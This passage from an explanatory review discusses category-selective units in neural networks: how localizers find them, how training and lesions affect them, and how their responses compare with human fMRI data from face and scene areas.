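| Lu and Wang | ResNet-50, last stage | Labels | 2.01% | 0.80% | Bodies, places, words, scrambled pictures |
| Lu and Wang | ResNet-50, last stage | Labels and captions | 7.01% | 3.09% | Same |
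| Mehrer and colleagues | AlexNet, deep layer | ImageNet labels | 9.3% | Not counted | Places |
| Mehrer and colleagues | AlexNet, deep layer | Ecoset labels | 12.2% | Not counted | Places |

The highest figures come from the study that compared faces with only one other category, and other differences between studies can also make their percentages misleading to compare. Lu and Wang's figures for faces, places, bodies and words add up to about 5.3% of the last stage of a trained ResNet-50, while Prince and colleagues found 14.6% in a layer of an *untrained* AlexNet. This doesn't show that training removes selectivity, because the networks, layers, pictures and tests all differed.

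### How training changes the counts

Comparisons within one study are safer because the pictures and the test stay the same. Mehrer and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on ecoset, their set of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Ecoset's categories include man, woman and child, so its labels train a network more directly to recognize people. With ecoset instead of ImageNet, the share of face-selective units rose from 9.3% to 12.2% in AlexNet and from 4.3% to 6.9% in vNet, a ten-layer network they designed to resemble the human visual system. They trained ten copies of each network, so differences in random starting weights are unlikely to explain the increase. But the test compared faces only with places, so some of the additional units may respond as strongly to bodies, animals or objects as to faces.

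Language had a larger effect in Lu and Wang's study. To train the caption-summarizing copy of their ResNet-50, they had another AI model write a caption for every training picture and a language model convert each caption into 768 numbers. The copy then had to predict those numbers from the picture while continuing to classify it. Its classification accuracy stayed at 76.1%, but the share of selective units in the last stage rose for every category:

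| Category | Original network | After caption training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The units were also less selective on average. Lu and Wang measured selectivity with a ratio like the face selectivity index, comparing the preferred category with all the others combined. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned by matching pictures with their captions, had more selective units with weaker selectivity too. They conclude that language spreads information about categories across more units.

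The difference may come from the extra training itself rather than from language. The caption-trained network had more training than the original, and the study had no control network given the same amount of extra training on a task unrelated to language. Any second task that requires richer output might have had a similar effect. Comparing with CLIP doesn't settle this, because CLIP was trained on different pictures as well as on captions. The fall in average selectivity is also ambiguous. If training pushed many weakly tuned units just over the threshold, the average would fall even if the selectivity of the original units didn't change.

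The opposite experiment removes faces from the training pictures. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived...*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed ImageNet pictures with human or primate faces, including cartoons and artwork. Face-detection software screened the pictures first, and then two people checked each one that remained. The researchers also dropped categories that had become too small, which left 662,619 training pictures in 736 categories, about half of the original collection. They trained an AlexNet on these pictures and compared it with an ordinary one.

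Xu and colleagues counted whole filters instead of units, averaging each filter's output over all positions. They showed the networks faces and 204 kinds of object, many more categories than fLoc includes. They counted a filter as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the category with the next-highest response. In the fifth convolutional layer, the ordinary network had four such filters out of 256 and the face-deprived network had two. On average, these filters responded 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next-highest category in the ordinary network, and 1.29 times as strongly in the deprived network. Five more deprived networks, each trained from scratch, had one or two face-selective filters each. In all the deprived networks, these filters also responded more to faces than to tools in pictures from an fMRI localizer.

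Xu and colleagues suggest that a network can build a response to faces from features it learned for other objects. That is plausible, but the deprivation was incomplete because the training set could still include dogs and cats, whose faces are laid out much like human ones. The deprived network also saw fewer pictures and categories, so the lack of human faces may not be the only reason for its weaker selectivity.

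The number of face-selective filters was a poor predictor of the deprived network's performance. Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on each network's outputs to recognize 133 people. The classifier was 69.3% accurate with the deprived network and 65.9% accurate with the ordinary one. The deprived network was somewhat worse at telling faces from objects, at 86.5% accuracy compared with 93.9%.

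Baek and colleagues ran a similar experiment and also found that removing faces reduces selectivity. In their samples, untrained networks had 4,267 face-selective units, networks trained on 500 ImageNet categories without recognizable faces had 2,452, networks trained on all of ImageNet had 3,561, and networks trained on ImageNet plus a category of faces had 3,585. Training lowered the count, contrary to what Prince and colleagues found. Baek and colleagues think that training strengthens the best-tuned units and eliminates weak ones.

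If many of the face-selective units in untrained networks would fail on a second image set, the drop in their number after training is weak evidence of how many robust face-selective units there are. The units' preferences were stronger than in untrained networks only when faces were added as a training category. Those networks were trained on the same face pictures that the researchers used in the study, so they may have learned to recognize that particular set.

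### Different localizers, different units

If a trained network had a fixed population of face-selective units, any reasonable localizer should find roughly the same ones. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested this by applying fLoc and their set of video frames to the same layers of the same 35 networks, with a t above 7 in both cases. They measured the agreement between the two lists of units, A and B, with the intersection over union:

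IoU = (number of units on both lists) / (number of units on at least one list).

If two localizers each select 1,000 units and share 400 of them, they select 1,600 different units in total, and the IoU is 25%. Two random selections of 1,000 units from a layer of 100,000 would share about ten, for an IoU of 0.5%. The overlap can therefore be far above chance even when most of the selected units are selected by only one localizer.

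A single localizer can select different units depending on which pictures it uses, because units near the threshold can pass with some pictures and fail with others. To measure this, the researchers split each image set into random halves 50 times and compared the units that each half selected. The units selected by the two localizers matched less closely than those selected by two halves of the same localizer, and Dipani and Ratan Murty describe the two localizers' sets as very different. The halves had fewer pictures, which makes the t threshold of 7 harder to reach, so the comparison probably understates how consistent each full localizer is.

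This is compatible with the finding that units selected with fLoc keep their preferences on the color probe set. That check tested whether the selected units still responded most to faces on average, while the overlap depends on whether each unit passes a strict threshold on both sets. A unit with a t of 8 on fLoc and 6 on the video frames prefers faces in both, but it passes the threshold only on fLoc. Such units will account for some of the disagreement. The rest comes from units with a strong preference in one set and little or none in the other, for instance because they depend on color.

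A percentage such as "3.6% of the units are face-selective" therefore depends on the network, the pictures and the rule used to classify units. A different localizer could give a different percentage, or the same percentage with mostly different units. Comparing two networks with the same localizer can also be misleading if one of them handles gray cut-outs on scrambled backgrounds better. That network might have more selective units than the other on fLoc but fewer on color photographs.

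Dipani and Ratan Murty recommend that researchers show their conclusions hold with more than one localizer. When reporting counts, it would be most informative to give the number of units each localizer selects and the number both select. The shared units are the best candidates for face-selective units in a broader sense, though two localizers can still share a bias. The same caution applies to experiments that switch off a network's "face-selective units", because a different localizer would have selected a different set of units.

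## What happens when selective units are switched off

A localizer finds units that respond to faces, but the network may not use those responses. A unit could have a t-value of 30 for faces against every other category and still have outgoing weights of zero, so deleting it would change nothing. A lesion, which sets the chosen units' outputs to zero, tests directly whether the network uses them by showing which tasks it then fails.

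*Representation with a capital 'R'*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, distinguishes the information a system encodes from the information it uses. For instance, experimenters can tell from the activity of face-selective neurons whether a picture shows a house or a chair, but the brain may not rely on those neurons to recognize houses and chairs. To find out whether it does, experimenters have to interfere with the neurons.

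### Lesions in a self-supervised AlexNet

Prince and colleagues ran this test on the units they had selected with fLoc. Their AlexNet had learned without labels, so it had no outputs for naming what was in a picture. They added a readout, a final layer that computes one weighted sum for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained only the readout, with a penalty on the total size of its weights. The penalty pushes most weights toward zero, so each class depends on relatively few units. With the penalty, 85.4% of the weights were smaller than 0.001, compared with 5.4% without it, and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

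The researchers measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. The intact network averaged 61.5% across classes. They then set every face-selective unit in all seven ReLU stages to zero and tested the network again without retraining it. They repeated this separately for scene-, body- and word-selective units, and each time calculated the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes.

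Picking the worst-hit classes from such a list risks the same circularity as picking selective units. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the researchers used half of them to find the ten classes whose accuracy fell most and the other half to measure the damage. Suppose a lesion changed the network's answers from right to wrong on a random tenth of each class's pictures and from wrong to right on another tenth, with no real difference between classes. The ten worst-hit classes would still show an average drop of about 24 points on the 25 pictures used to choose them, but about zero on the other 25.

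The measured effect was much larger than that, and it held up on the second half of the pictures. The ten classes most hurt by the face-unit lesion lost an average of 53.2 points, but they gained 2.4 points when the researchers switched off the scene units instead. A class can gain when a lesion weakens another class competing for the top five places. The other lesions showed similar contrasts. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from the face and scene lesions had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation between pairs of lesions was 0.02.

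Prince and colleagues also tested whether the selective units' average response to each class before the lesion predicted that class's change in accuracy afterward. Accuracy tended to fall more for classes that had activated the units more strongly, with a mean correlation of −0.57 across the four lesions. That accounts for about a third of the variation between classes. The correlation was −0.61 for the face units alone, −0.60 when they switched off only the face units in the first fully connected layer, and −0.54 when they switched off only the top 1% in each layer. When they switched off random groups of the same size in each layer, the correlation was close to zero and no classes stood out.

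Part of this correlation follows from how lesions work. Zeroing a unit with an output of 8 changes the next layer's input eight times as much as zeroing a unit with an output of 1, and zeroing a unit that is already at 0 changes nothing. Lesioning a group therefore causes a larger disturbance for classes that strongly activate it, even if the group carries no special information about them. The random groups don't rule out this explanation, because they mix units with many different preferences. Most classes probably activate them about equally, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The contrast between face and scene lesions is better evidence, because each group consists of units with similar preferences and the two lesions damaged different classes.

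Another experiment suggests that selective units in different layers depend on one another. Prince and colleagues switched off face-selective units in only the first five ReLU stages, then measured responses in the sixth. Responses to faces fell sharply relative to those to the other categories. Scene, body and word units showed the same pattern.

### Dogs, seat belts and cradles

ImageNet has no class for faces, bodies or words, so the researchers could not know in advance which classes would suffer.

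| Units switched off | Classes among the worst affected |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds; seat belts; cradles |
| Body-selective | Animals; articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Some kinds of place; large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects; padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

Switching off the face units makes the network worse at recognizing seat belts and cradles, which supports the name "face units". Photographs of seat belts usually show a person wearing one, and photographs of cradles tend to show babies. The network apparently uses the person as evidence for the object, and loses that evidence when the units are switched off. Splitting the seat belt photographs into those with a visible face and those without would be a simple check. If the name is right, most of the drop in accuracy should be in the photographs with a face.

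The effect on dog breeds is harder to reconcile with the name "face-selective". Perhaps the units respond to the layout that dog and human faces share. A unit can prefer human faces and still respond enough to dogs to help tell breeds apart. Dog breeds may also be easily disrupted classes. With 120 of them, a modest disturbance can push the right breed out of the top five while the network still recognizes the animal as a dog. Counting how often the lesioned network chose another breed would help separate the two explanations.

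The experiment can't show that the network lost the ability to recognize faces, because it didn't test face recognition. The effect of a lesion depends on what the readout has learned to do. If the readout had been trained to name people, the same units might have mattered mainly for that. Here, they are units that respond most to faces and that this classifier uses for dogs and for objects often seen with people. That description is clumsy, but it fits the evidence better than "face units".

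AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder of their Topo-Omni model, then had the model categorize faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Its accuracy on faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on the other three categories remained largely intact. Suppressing body-, scene- or object-selective units had little effect on faces. When they instead drove 15% of the face-selective units in the "face" direction, the model classified nearly every picture as a face. Driving the other groups had similar but much weaker effects.

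This result supports the label "face-selective" more strongly than worse recognition of seat belts does, though the task was close to the one that defined the units. A model that can no longer detect faces may have lost only the distinction the localizer measured. The experiment doesn't show whether those units also help distinguish one person from another.

In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also tested units on the ability their label suggests, in this case reading. They used pictures from neuroscience experiments to find word-selective units in models that take both images and text. Switching these units off impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension intact. Switching off random units did not have this selective effect.

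### Starting from the damage

All these experiments select units by their responses and then measure the damage from switching them off. Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, instead selected units by the damage. They trained one VGG-16 both to recognize 1,714 people and to classify objects into 423 categories, then lesioned filters and ranked them by how much performance on each task dropped. They classed the top 20% of filters for each task in the last convolutional layer, about 100 of 512, as face-specific or object-specific.

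In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025), switching off this network's face-specific filters cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, a fall of about 62 points (the paper prints 59.8). Switching off the object-specific filters cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%, a fall of about 31 points.

Large drops are expected because the researchers chose filters whose removal caused them. It is more informative that the two tasks depended on distinct sets of filters, although nothing in the network's design separated the tasks. The separation was clearest in the last convolutional layer. An accuracy of 30% is still far above the 0.06% expected from guessing among 1,714 people, so the remaining filters carried a good deal of information about identity.

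The lesion ranking also finds filters that a localizer might miss, because a filter could help tell people apart without responding more to faces than to objects on average. The best selectivity measure that Lado and Dobs tried agreed only weakly with this ranking.

To test whether the network needed the specialized filters, Miao and Dobs then retrained it with the face filters either zeroed once at the start, so that they could recover, or held at zero throughout. In both cases, accuracy on faces matched or exceeded its original level as long as the retraining included faces. The network recovered on both tasks even with the face and object filters permanently off.

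The recovered network did not seem to have repurposed its object filters for faces. After it was retrained without the face filters, switching off the object filters hurt object recognition about as much as it had originally. Miao and Dobs didn't identify which filters supported face recognition after retraining, so they can't tell whether the network developed new face-specific filters or spread the task more widely. They also lesioned only one layer, and any specialized units in earlier layers could have helped with the recovery.

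Switching off units without retraining the network can show that they are necessary to the network as trained, but not that the task requires units of that kind.

### The earlier dispute over class-selective units

Before researchers used fLoc on networks, they argued about the importance of class-selective units, which respond mostly to one of the classes a network has learned to name. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed single units from image classifiers (this literature calls such lesions "ablations") and found that the more class-selective units were no more important than the rest. Networks with more selective units did not do better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might mislead people about how networks work.

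*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou and colleagues, 2018) argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that classified 365 kinds of place, removing a unit selective for beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but greatly reduced accuracy on classes where beds matter. An average drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes totals 73 points, which could mean a loss of about 24 points in each of three classes, or more if accuracy on other classes rose slightly.

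*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) notes that the class hurt most in such experiments is not always the one the unit prefers. It also argues that removing a unit from a trained network shows whether the network relies on that unit, but not whether the network needed to develop a selective unit. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity. Networks often performed as well or better with less selectivity, while forcing more selectivity lowered accuracy.

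Later evidence is more mixed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective units appear within the first few passes through the training data, and that removing them at that stage does more damage than removing them later. These units may help a network start learning but matter less once training is finished. The paper also describes earlier evidence that selectivity can be beneficial when researchers remove groups of units instead of single ones.

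Prince and colleagues' results are consistent with the earlier studies, which also tended to find damage when large groups of units were removed and each class was examined separately. But the earlier results don't directly predict what removing face units will do, because a unit that responds to one ImageNet class out of 1,000 has a much narrower preference than one that passes fLoc's test for faces.

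### A failed test in language models

Switching off the units that a localizer selects can also provide evidence against the localizer. *The LLM Language Network*, a 2024 study, found language-selective units in language models by comparing sentences with strings of non-words. Removing those units impaired the models' performance on language tasks. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the approach to mathematics and to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

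The researchers tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind localizer compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. The mathematics localizer compared 100 sums with large numbers with 100 sums with small ones. For each unit, they averaged the output over all the words in a prompt and computed Welch's t between the two conditions. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times.

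Switching off the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than switching off the control units on any of six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, switching off the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than switching off the top units or random ones. The localizers also didn't separate mathematics from theory of mind. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, switching off the top mathematics units reduced accuracy more than switching off the top theory-of-mind units.

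Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on whether contrast localizers find units that matter. But their bottom group, which they describe as having low activation, contains the units with the lowest t. These units have large negative values, so they respond more to the control condition. The least selective units respond equally to both conditions and have a t near zero. For the mathematics localizer, the control condition is easy arithmetic, so the bottom units might well help with mathematics. A group with t near zero would have been a better test of whether selectivity matters.

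The theory-of-mind localizer was also very small, with ten stories in each condition. Even if the model had no real preferences, the top 1% of units would have an average effect size d of about 1.35 with that few stories. Many of the selected units could therefore have been selected by chance. The models also had to answer by producing the letter of an option, so a lesion that disrupted this skill would look like a loss of mathematical or social reasoning.

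Because of these weaknesses, the experiment is stronger evidence against these particular localizers than against specialization in language models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, traced which neurons models used for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that rely on the same brain network in people tended to use overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that rely on different networks used distinct ones. Language models may therefore have specialized neurons that a contrast between two short sets of prompts fails to find.

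The choice of localizer can considerably change the result of a lesion study. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which covers 13 language models, the estimated effect for the first prediction was 0.59 with one localizer but 0.19 and 0.14 with two others. The 95% interval for the first estimate doesn't overlap with the intervals for the other two.

### What to compare a lesion with

Switching off random units is the usual control, but matching only the number and layer of the selective units isn't enough. Many units in a ReLU network output zero for most pictures, and switching those off has almost no effect. If selective units are more active than average, switching them off will do more damage than switching off random ones, even if their selectivity is irrelevant. The random groups should also match the selective units' typical activity. There should be many groups, since a single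 one might happen to include an important unit.

Switching off a second group of units with a different preference is more informative, provided that the researchers test several tasks. If face units matter for faces and scene units for scenes, switching off each group should most impair the task that matches its preference. This pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation, rules out the possibility that one group is more important for every task or that one task is easier to disrupt.

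Even a double dissociation can mislead. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* points to evidence that single-lesion experiments can give a false picture of causes. One reason is redundancy. If two groups of units both detect faces and either is sufficient, removing either one alone leaves performance intact, so a researcher who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Their role becomes visible only when both are removed. The mixed-selective units that van Dyck and Dobs found, which respond to both faces and bodies, are an obvious candidate for such a backup. A good test would switch off the face-selective and mixed-selective units separately, then together.

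### Why zero is not always "off"

Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it can also give the next layer an input unlike anything it received in training. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for faces and 4 for everything else. A unit in the next layer adds this to the output of a car detector, subtracts 4, and applies ReLU. If the detector outputs 3 for a car, the result is normally 4 + 3 − 4 = 3. With the first unit set to zero, the sum is −1 and the result is 0. The second unit no longer responds to the car, even though the first unit didn't help distinguish cars from other objects.

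Replacing the unit's output with its average avoids most of this. The average over equal numbers of faces and other pictures is 4.5, which gives a result of 3.5 for the car. The unit no longer distinguishes faces from anything else, but the next layer still receives input close to what it normally gets. Researchers can also replace the unit's output with its output for a different, randomly chosen picture, which preserves its usual variation as well. If a deficit appears with zeroing but not with either substitute, the cause is probably the abnormal input and not the missing information.

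Zero is a fairly normal output for a ReLU unit that is inactive for most pictures, so this problem may be small for the most selective units in AlexNet. It may be larger in the language models that Jamaa and colleagues tested, because the outputs they zeroed can be positive or negative and may not average near zero.

Zeroing can also affect units outside the chosen set. Prince and colleagues' AlexNet uses group normalization, which rescales the outputs of a group of filters by their shared mean and standard deviation. When zeroing changes some of those outputs, the rescaling changes the others too, including outputs that don't otherwise depend on the zeroed units.

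## How the units compare with the brain's face and scene areas

Lesions show how a network uses its face-selective units, but not whether those units resemble the FFA. Both can respond most strongly to faces but differ in their responses to other images. For example, the second-strongest response might be to a dog's face in one and to a clock in the other. To look for a closer resemblance, researchers show people and networks the same pictures and compare the responses.

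To compare the units with the brain directly, researchers average the responses of all the face-selective units to each picture, do the same for the voxels of the fusiform face area (FFA), and correlate the two lists of averages. They fit no parameters, so the correlation depends only on how similar the two response profiles already are.

The alternative is an encoding model, which predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of units:

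predicted response = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on one set of pictures and test the predictions on another. Combining units makes sense because a voxel pools a vast number of neurons, so there is no reason to expect any single unit to match it. But a good score may reflect the fitting as much as the units.

Either method can also use representational geometry, meaning which pictures produce similar response patterns. For every pair of pictures, researchers calculate the distance between the two patterns across all the voxels in a region or all the units in a group. They then correlate the brain's distances with the network's. With 515 pictures, there are 132,355 pairs. Geometry is a more detailed test than the average response because two pictures can produce the same average by activating different voxels.

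### The noise ceiling

Voxel responses vary from one viewing to the next, so even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with them. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that without a ceiling, a low score could reflect either a poor model or poor data.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling from repeated viewings. They correlate the responses from one half of the viewings with those from the other half, then apply the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how well two complete sets of data would agree:

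reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

If the halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.67, meaning that 67% of the variance in the measured responses comes from the pictures and the rest is noise. A perfect model would therefore explain 67% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.67, or 0.82. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* identifies treating the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation as a common mistake. A model with a correlation of 0.6 would then seem to have reached 90% of the maximum, when the correct figure is 73%.

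To compare two systems that may both be noisy, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

corrected r = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂).

A standard network has no noise, so its reliability is 1, and the correction therefore raises a correlation between two people more than one between a person and a network. The conference abstract *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.71 between people and 0.56 between people and models, across nine brain regions. These figures are apparently uncorrected, because the corrected agreement between people in the full paper is close to 1. If so, the reliability of one person's data is about 0.71, and a perfect model would score about 0.84. The models reached about two-thirds of that, so the corrected gap is about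 0.33, more than twice the raw gap of 0.15.

A noise ceiling does not account for how much people differ from one another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that researchers also report how well one brain matches another. By this standard, a model succeeds if it resembles a person's brain as closely as other people's brains do.

### Sparse positive weights

A layer can have tens of thousands of units, so an encoding model trained on 1,000 pictures can generally reproduce a voxel's responses to those pictures exactly, using any of infinitely many sets of weights. Testing the model on new pictures shows whether the weights fit only noise, but it doesn't show whether the units are tuned like the voxel.

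If an encoding model allows negative weights, it can predict a face-selective voxel from a scene-selective unit. Suppose the unit responds at 1 to scenes, 0.5 to objects and 0 to faces, and a voxel in the FFA responds at 0 to scenes, 0.5 to objects and 1 to faces. The voxel's response is always 1 minus the unit's, so a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 predict it perfectly. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* uses faces and scenes to show that typical encoding analyses can't tell aligned tuning from misaligned tuning.

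Prince and colleagues added three restrictions. They predicted each region only from units with the matching preference, so only face-selective units could contribute to the FFA. They allowed no negative weights. They also penalized the total size of the weights, by minimizing

(1/2n) × Σ(measured − predicted)² + α × (w₁ + w₂ + …), with every w ≥ 0,

where n is the number of training pictures and α sets the strength of the penalty. A unit has to improve the prediction enough to pay for its weight, so most weights end up at zero and each voxel depends on a few units. In the example above, the best weight for the scene unit would be zero, and the prediction would fail, as it should.

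The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people were scanned while they viewed photographs of everyday scenes, each shown three times. For each person, the researchers used 1,000 photographs to fit the weights and another 1,000 to choose the best layer. They tested the predictions on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. The network was the self-supervised AlexNet from the lesion experiments.

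| Region | Preferred category | Correlation for average response | Correlation for geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA-1 (one part of the FFA) | Faces | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| PPA | Scenes | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Extrastriate body area | Bodies | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Visual word form area 1 | Words | 0.28 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance in the measured responses, and 0.69 for nearly half. Some of the remaining variance is noise, which Prince and colleagues estimated with a method from *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*. The method treats each measurement as the sum of a signal and a noise sample, and uses repeated viewings to estimate how each varies. The team plotted the resulting noise ceilings next to the scores but did not divide the scores by them. If the ceiling were about 0.84, as the abstract's figures suggest for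 a typical region, dividing by it would give roughly 0.69 for FFA-1 and 0.82 for the PPA.

When the regression weights were restricted to be sparse and positive, the units that best predicted a region were nearly always those with the matching preference. With ordinary regression, units selective for any of the four categories predicted all the regions reasonably well. Selective units from an untrained network and two models of simple image statistics did significantly worse than the trained network's selective units in 31 of 33 comparisons of the average response.

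A network trained only to recognize 3,372 people also did worse, correlating with FFA-1 at 0.32, even though the encoding model could use every unit in a layer instead of only the face-selective ones. This is evidence that the FFA's responses to everyday photographs depend on more than the features that distinguish one person from another. It is weaker evidence about how the FFA responds to different faces. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that the 515 photographs were not designed to test those responses, and a network trained only on faces has had no training relevant to other things in the photographs, such as kitchens and giraffes.

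A model's output can also correlate highly with a brain area's responses across mixed photographs without matching them in detail. Suppose 100 of the 515 pictures contain a face, and the FFA's average response is 2 to those and 1 to the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A model that output 1 for "face" and 0 for "no face" would correlate with the FFA at 0.62, although it treats all faces alike and all other pictures alike. The correlation between such a label and the FFA on the same photographs would be a useful baseline for any network.

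### Forty kinds of picture

Janini and Cichy compared profiles without fitting any weights. They assembled 5,152 pictures in 40 conditions, most of them modeled on well-known experiments on the FFA and PPA, and scanned 32 people. Each condition appeared in five blocks of 16 seconds, so the brain measurements are averages over many pictures of one kind. Averaging over people as well made them very reliable (0.985 for the FFA and 0.992 for the PPA), so measurement noise can't explain any sizable mismatch.

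The response profile of the face-selective units correlated with that of the FFA at 0.73, averaged over eight self-supervised ResNet-50s. The scene-selective units correlated with the PPA at 0.93. To test whether these correlations came mainly from the preferred category, the researchers recalculated them without its pictures, and they fell to 0.59 for the FFA and 0.83 for the PPA. The units therefore resemble the regions partly in how they respond to things other than faces or scenes, which selectivity alone does not guarantee.

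They then tested individual effects, first checking that each one appeared in their own brain data.

| Comparison | Brain | Selective units in the eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded or angular textures and objects | FFA responded more to rounded ones, PPA more to angular ones | Same direction |
| Animals, large objects and small objects | FFA responded most to animals, PPA most to large objects | Same direction |
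| Texforms of those animals and objects | Same preferences | Same direction |
| Animal faces, or objects that look like faces, against ordinary objects | FFA responded more to the faces | Same direction |
| Cartoon faces against objects | FFA responded more to cartoons | One network agreed; four did the reverse |
| Eyes alone against objects | FFA responded more to eyes | Four agreed; three did the reverse |
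| Empty rooms against their rearranged surfaces, or against one piece of furniture | PPA responded more to rooms | Same direction |
| Empty rooms against four pieces of furniture | PPA responded more to rooms | Three agreed; four did the reverse |
| Objects, desktops and other reachable surfaces, and larger spaces | PPA response rose in that order | Same direction |
| Category against image size | Category had the larger effect | True of face units in four networks and scene units in two |

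The texforms keep a picture's texture but lose its overall shape. At least nine people guessed what each one showed, and it stayed in the set only if their answers mostly differed. Both the FFA and the face units still responded more to animal texforms than to object texforms. So part of what they share is a response to visual features that animals tend to have, whether or not people can recognize the animal.

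"Same direction" is a lenient standard. The researchers counted the networks in which an effect was significant and tested whether chance could produce that many, assuming a 5% false-positive rate in each network. The face units' preference for animal texforms over small-object texforms had p = 0.0004, which corresponds to a significant effect in only three or four of the eight networks. The test also doesn't require the effect to be as large in the network as in the brain.

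The failures may not be specific to faces. The cartoons were black line drawings, while the objects were photographs, and networks trained on photographs may respond weakly to any line drawing. Adding line drawings of objects would show whether this explains the failures.

The furniture result weakens the comparison with the PPA more. In half of the networks, the scene units responded more to a group of furniture than to an empty room. The PPA responds more to empty rooms, which Epstein and Kanwisher took as evidence that it responds to spatial layout. Janini and Cichy suggest that the training pictures may be responsible, since about 35% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures showed a space large enough to walk through but only 0.2% showed an empty room.

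Some of the difference may also come from the backgrounds. The rooms filled 70% of the picture's width and height and had a black surround, while the furniture stood on gray, and these networks are sensitive to how much of the frame a picture fills. The backgrounds can't explain all of the difference, because the scene units also responded more to intact rooms than to rearranged surfaces with matching backgrounds.

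### Single photographs and the human standard

Dipani and Ratan Murty used the same 515 photographs and eight people as Prince and colleagues, but correlated profiles directly. They first measured how well people agree with one another. After correction for noise, the median correlation between two people's responses was 0.98 in the FFA and 1.01 in the PPA. The corrected value can slightly exceed 1 because the correction divides by estimated reliabilities, which can be too low. Within each area, the ranking of the photographs by response is therefore almost identical across people.

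None of the 35 networks came close to the human standard. The best, a vision transformer called SigLIP2, fell short by 0.32 for face units, 0.31 for scene units and 0.25 for body units. The gaps in geometry were larger, at 0.43 for faces, 0.75 for scenes and 0.62 for bodies. The networks also differed considerably from one another, unlike the eight people, who clustered tightly.

The FFA's responses were more similar to those of several other category-selective regions in the human brain than to those of the networks' face units. This may be partly because most photographs of a person show both a face and a body, so a region that responds to bodies will have a profile somewhat like the FFA's even if it is insensitive to faces. But the networks were given the same photographs, so this overlap could also have made their face units' responses more similar to the FFA's.

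To check whether the result depended on how they chose the units, the researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds from t > 3 to t > 11 and with a second localizer, and the gap remained. They also matched each voxel with the unit in the layer, regardless of selectivity, whose responses to 485 other photographs were most like the voxel's, then tested these units on the original 515. The median gap across networks was still 0.22 for both the FFA and the PPA, and 0.50 and 0.61, respectively, for their geometry. Choosing better units from the same layer would therefore not be enough to close the gap.

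To find out what caused the mismatch, Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for photographs that produced very different responses in one person and one network, and formed hypotheses about what those photographs had in common. To avoid circularity, they tested the hypotheses on seven other people, ten networks and new photographs, and some of the hypotheses failed.

Three differences stood out:

- **Human and animal faces.** The FFA responded fairly similarly to both, while the face units responded much more to human ones.
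- **Scenes with and without people.** People in a scene strongly reduced the response of the PPA, but had a weaker effect on the scene units.
- **Bare and covered limbs.** The body units were highly sensitive to whether arms and legs were visible, while the human body area was much less so.

The first and third differences fit the researchers' view that the units depend heavily on the particular features of the localizer's pictures. fLoc's faces are all human, so it tends to select units that respond specifically to human faces. People in a scene may affect the PPA for a different reason. Viewers tend to attend to other people, which could weaken their response to the surroundings, and a standard network has no comparable shifts of attention.

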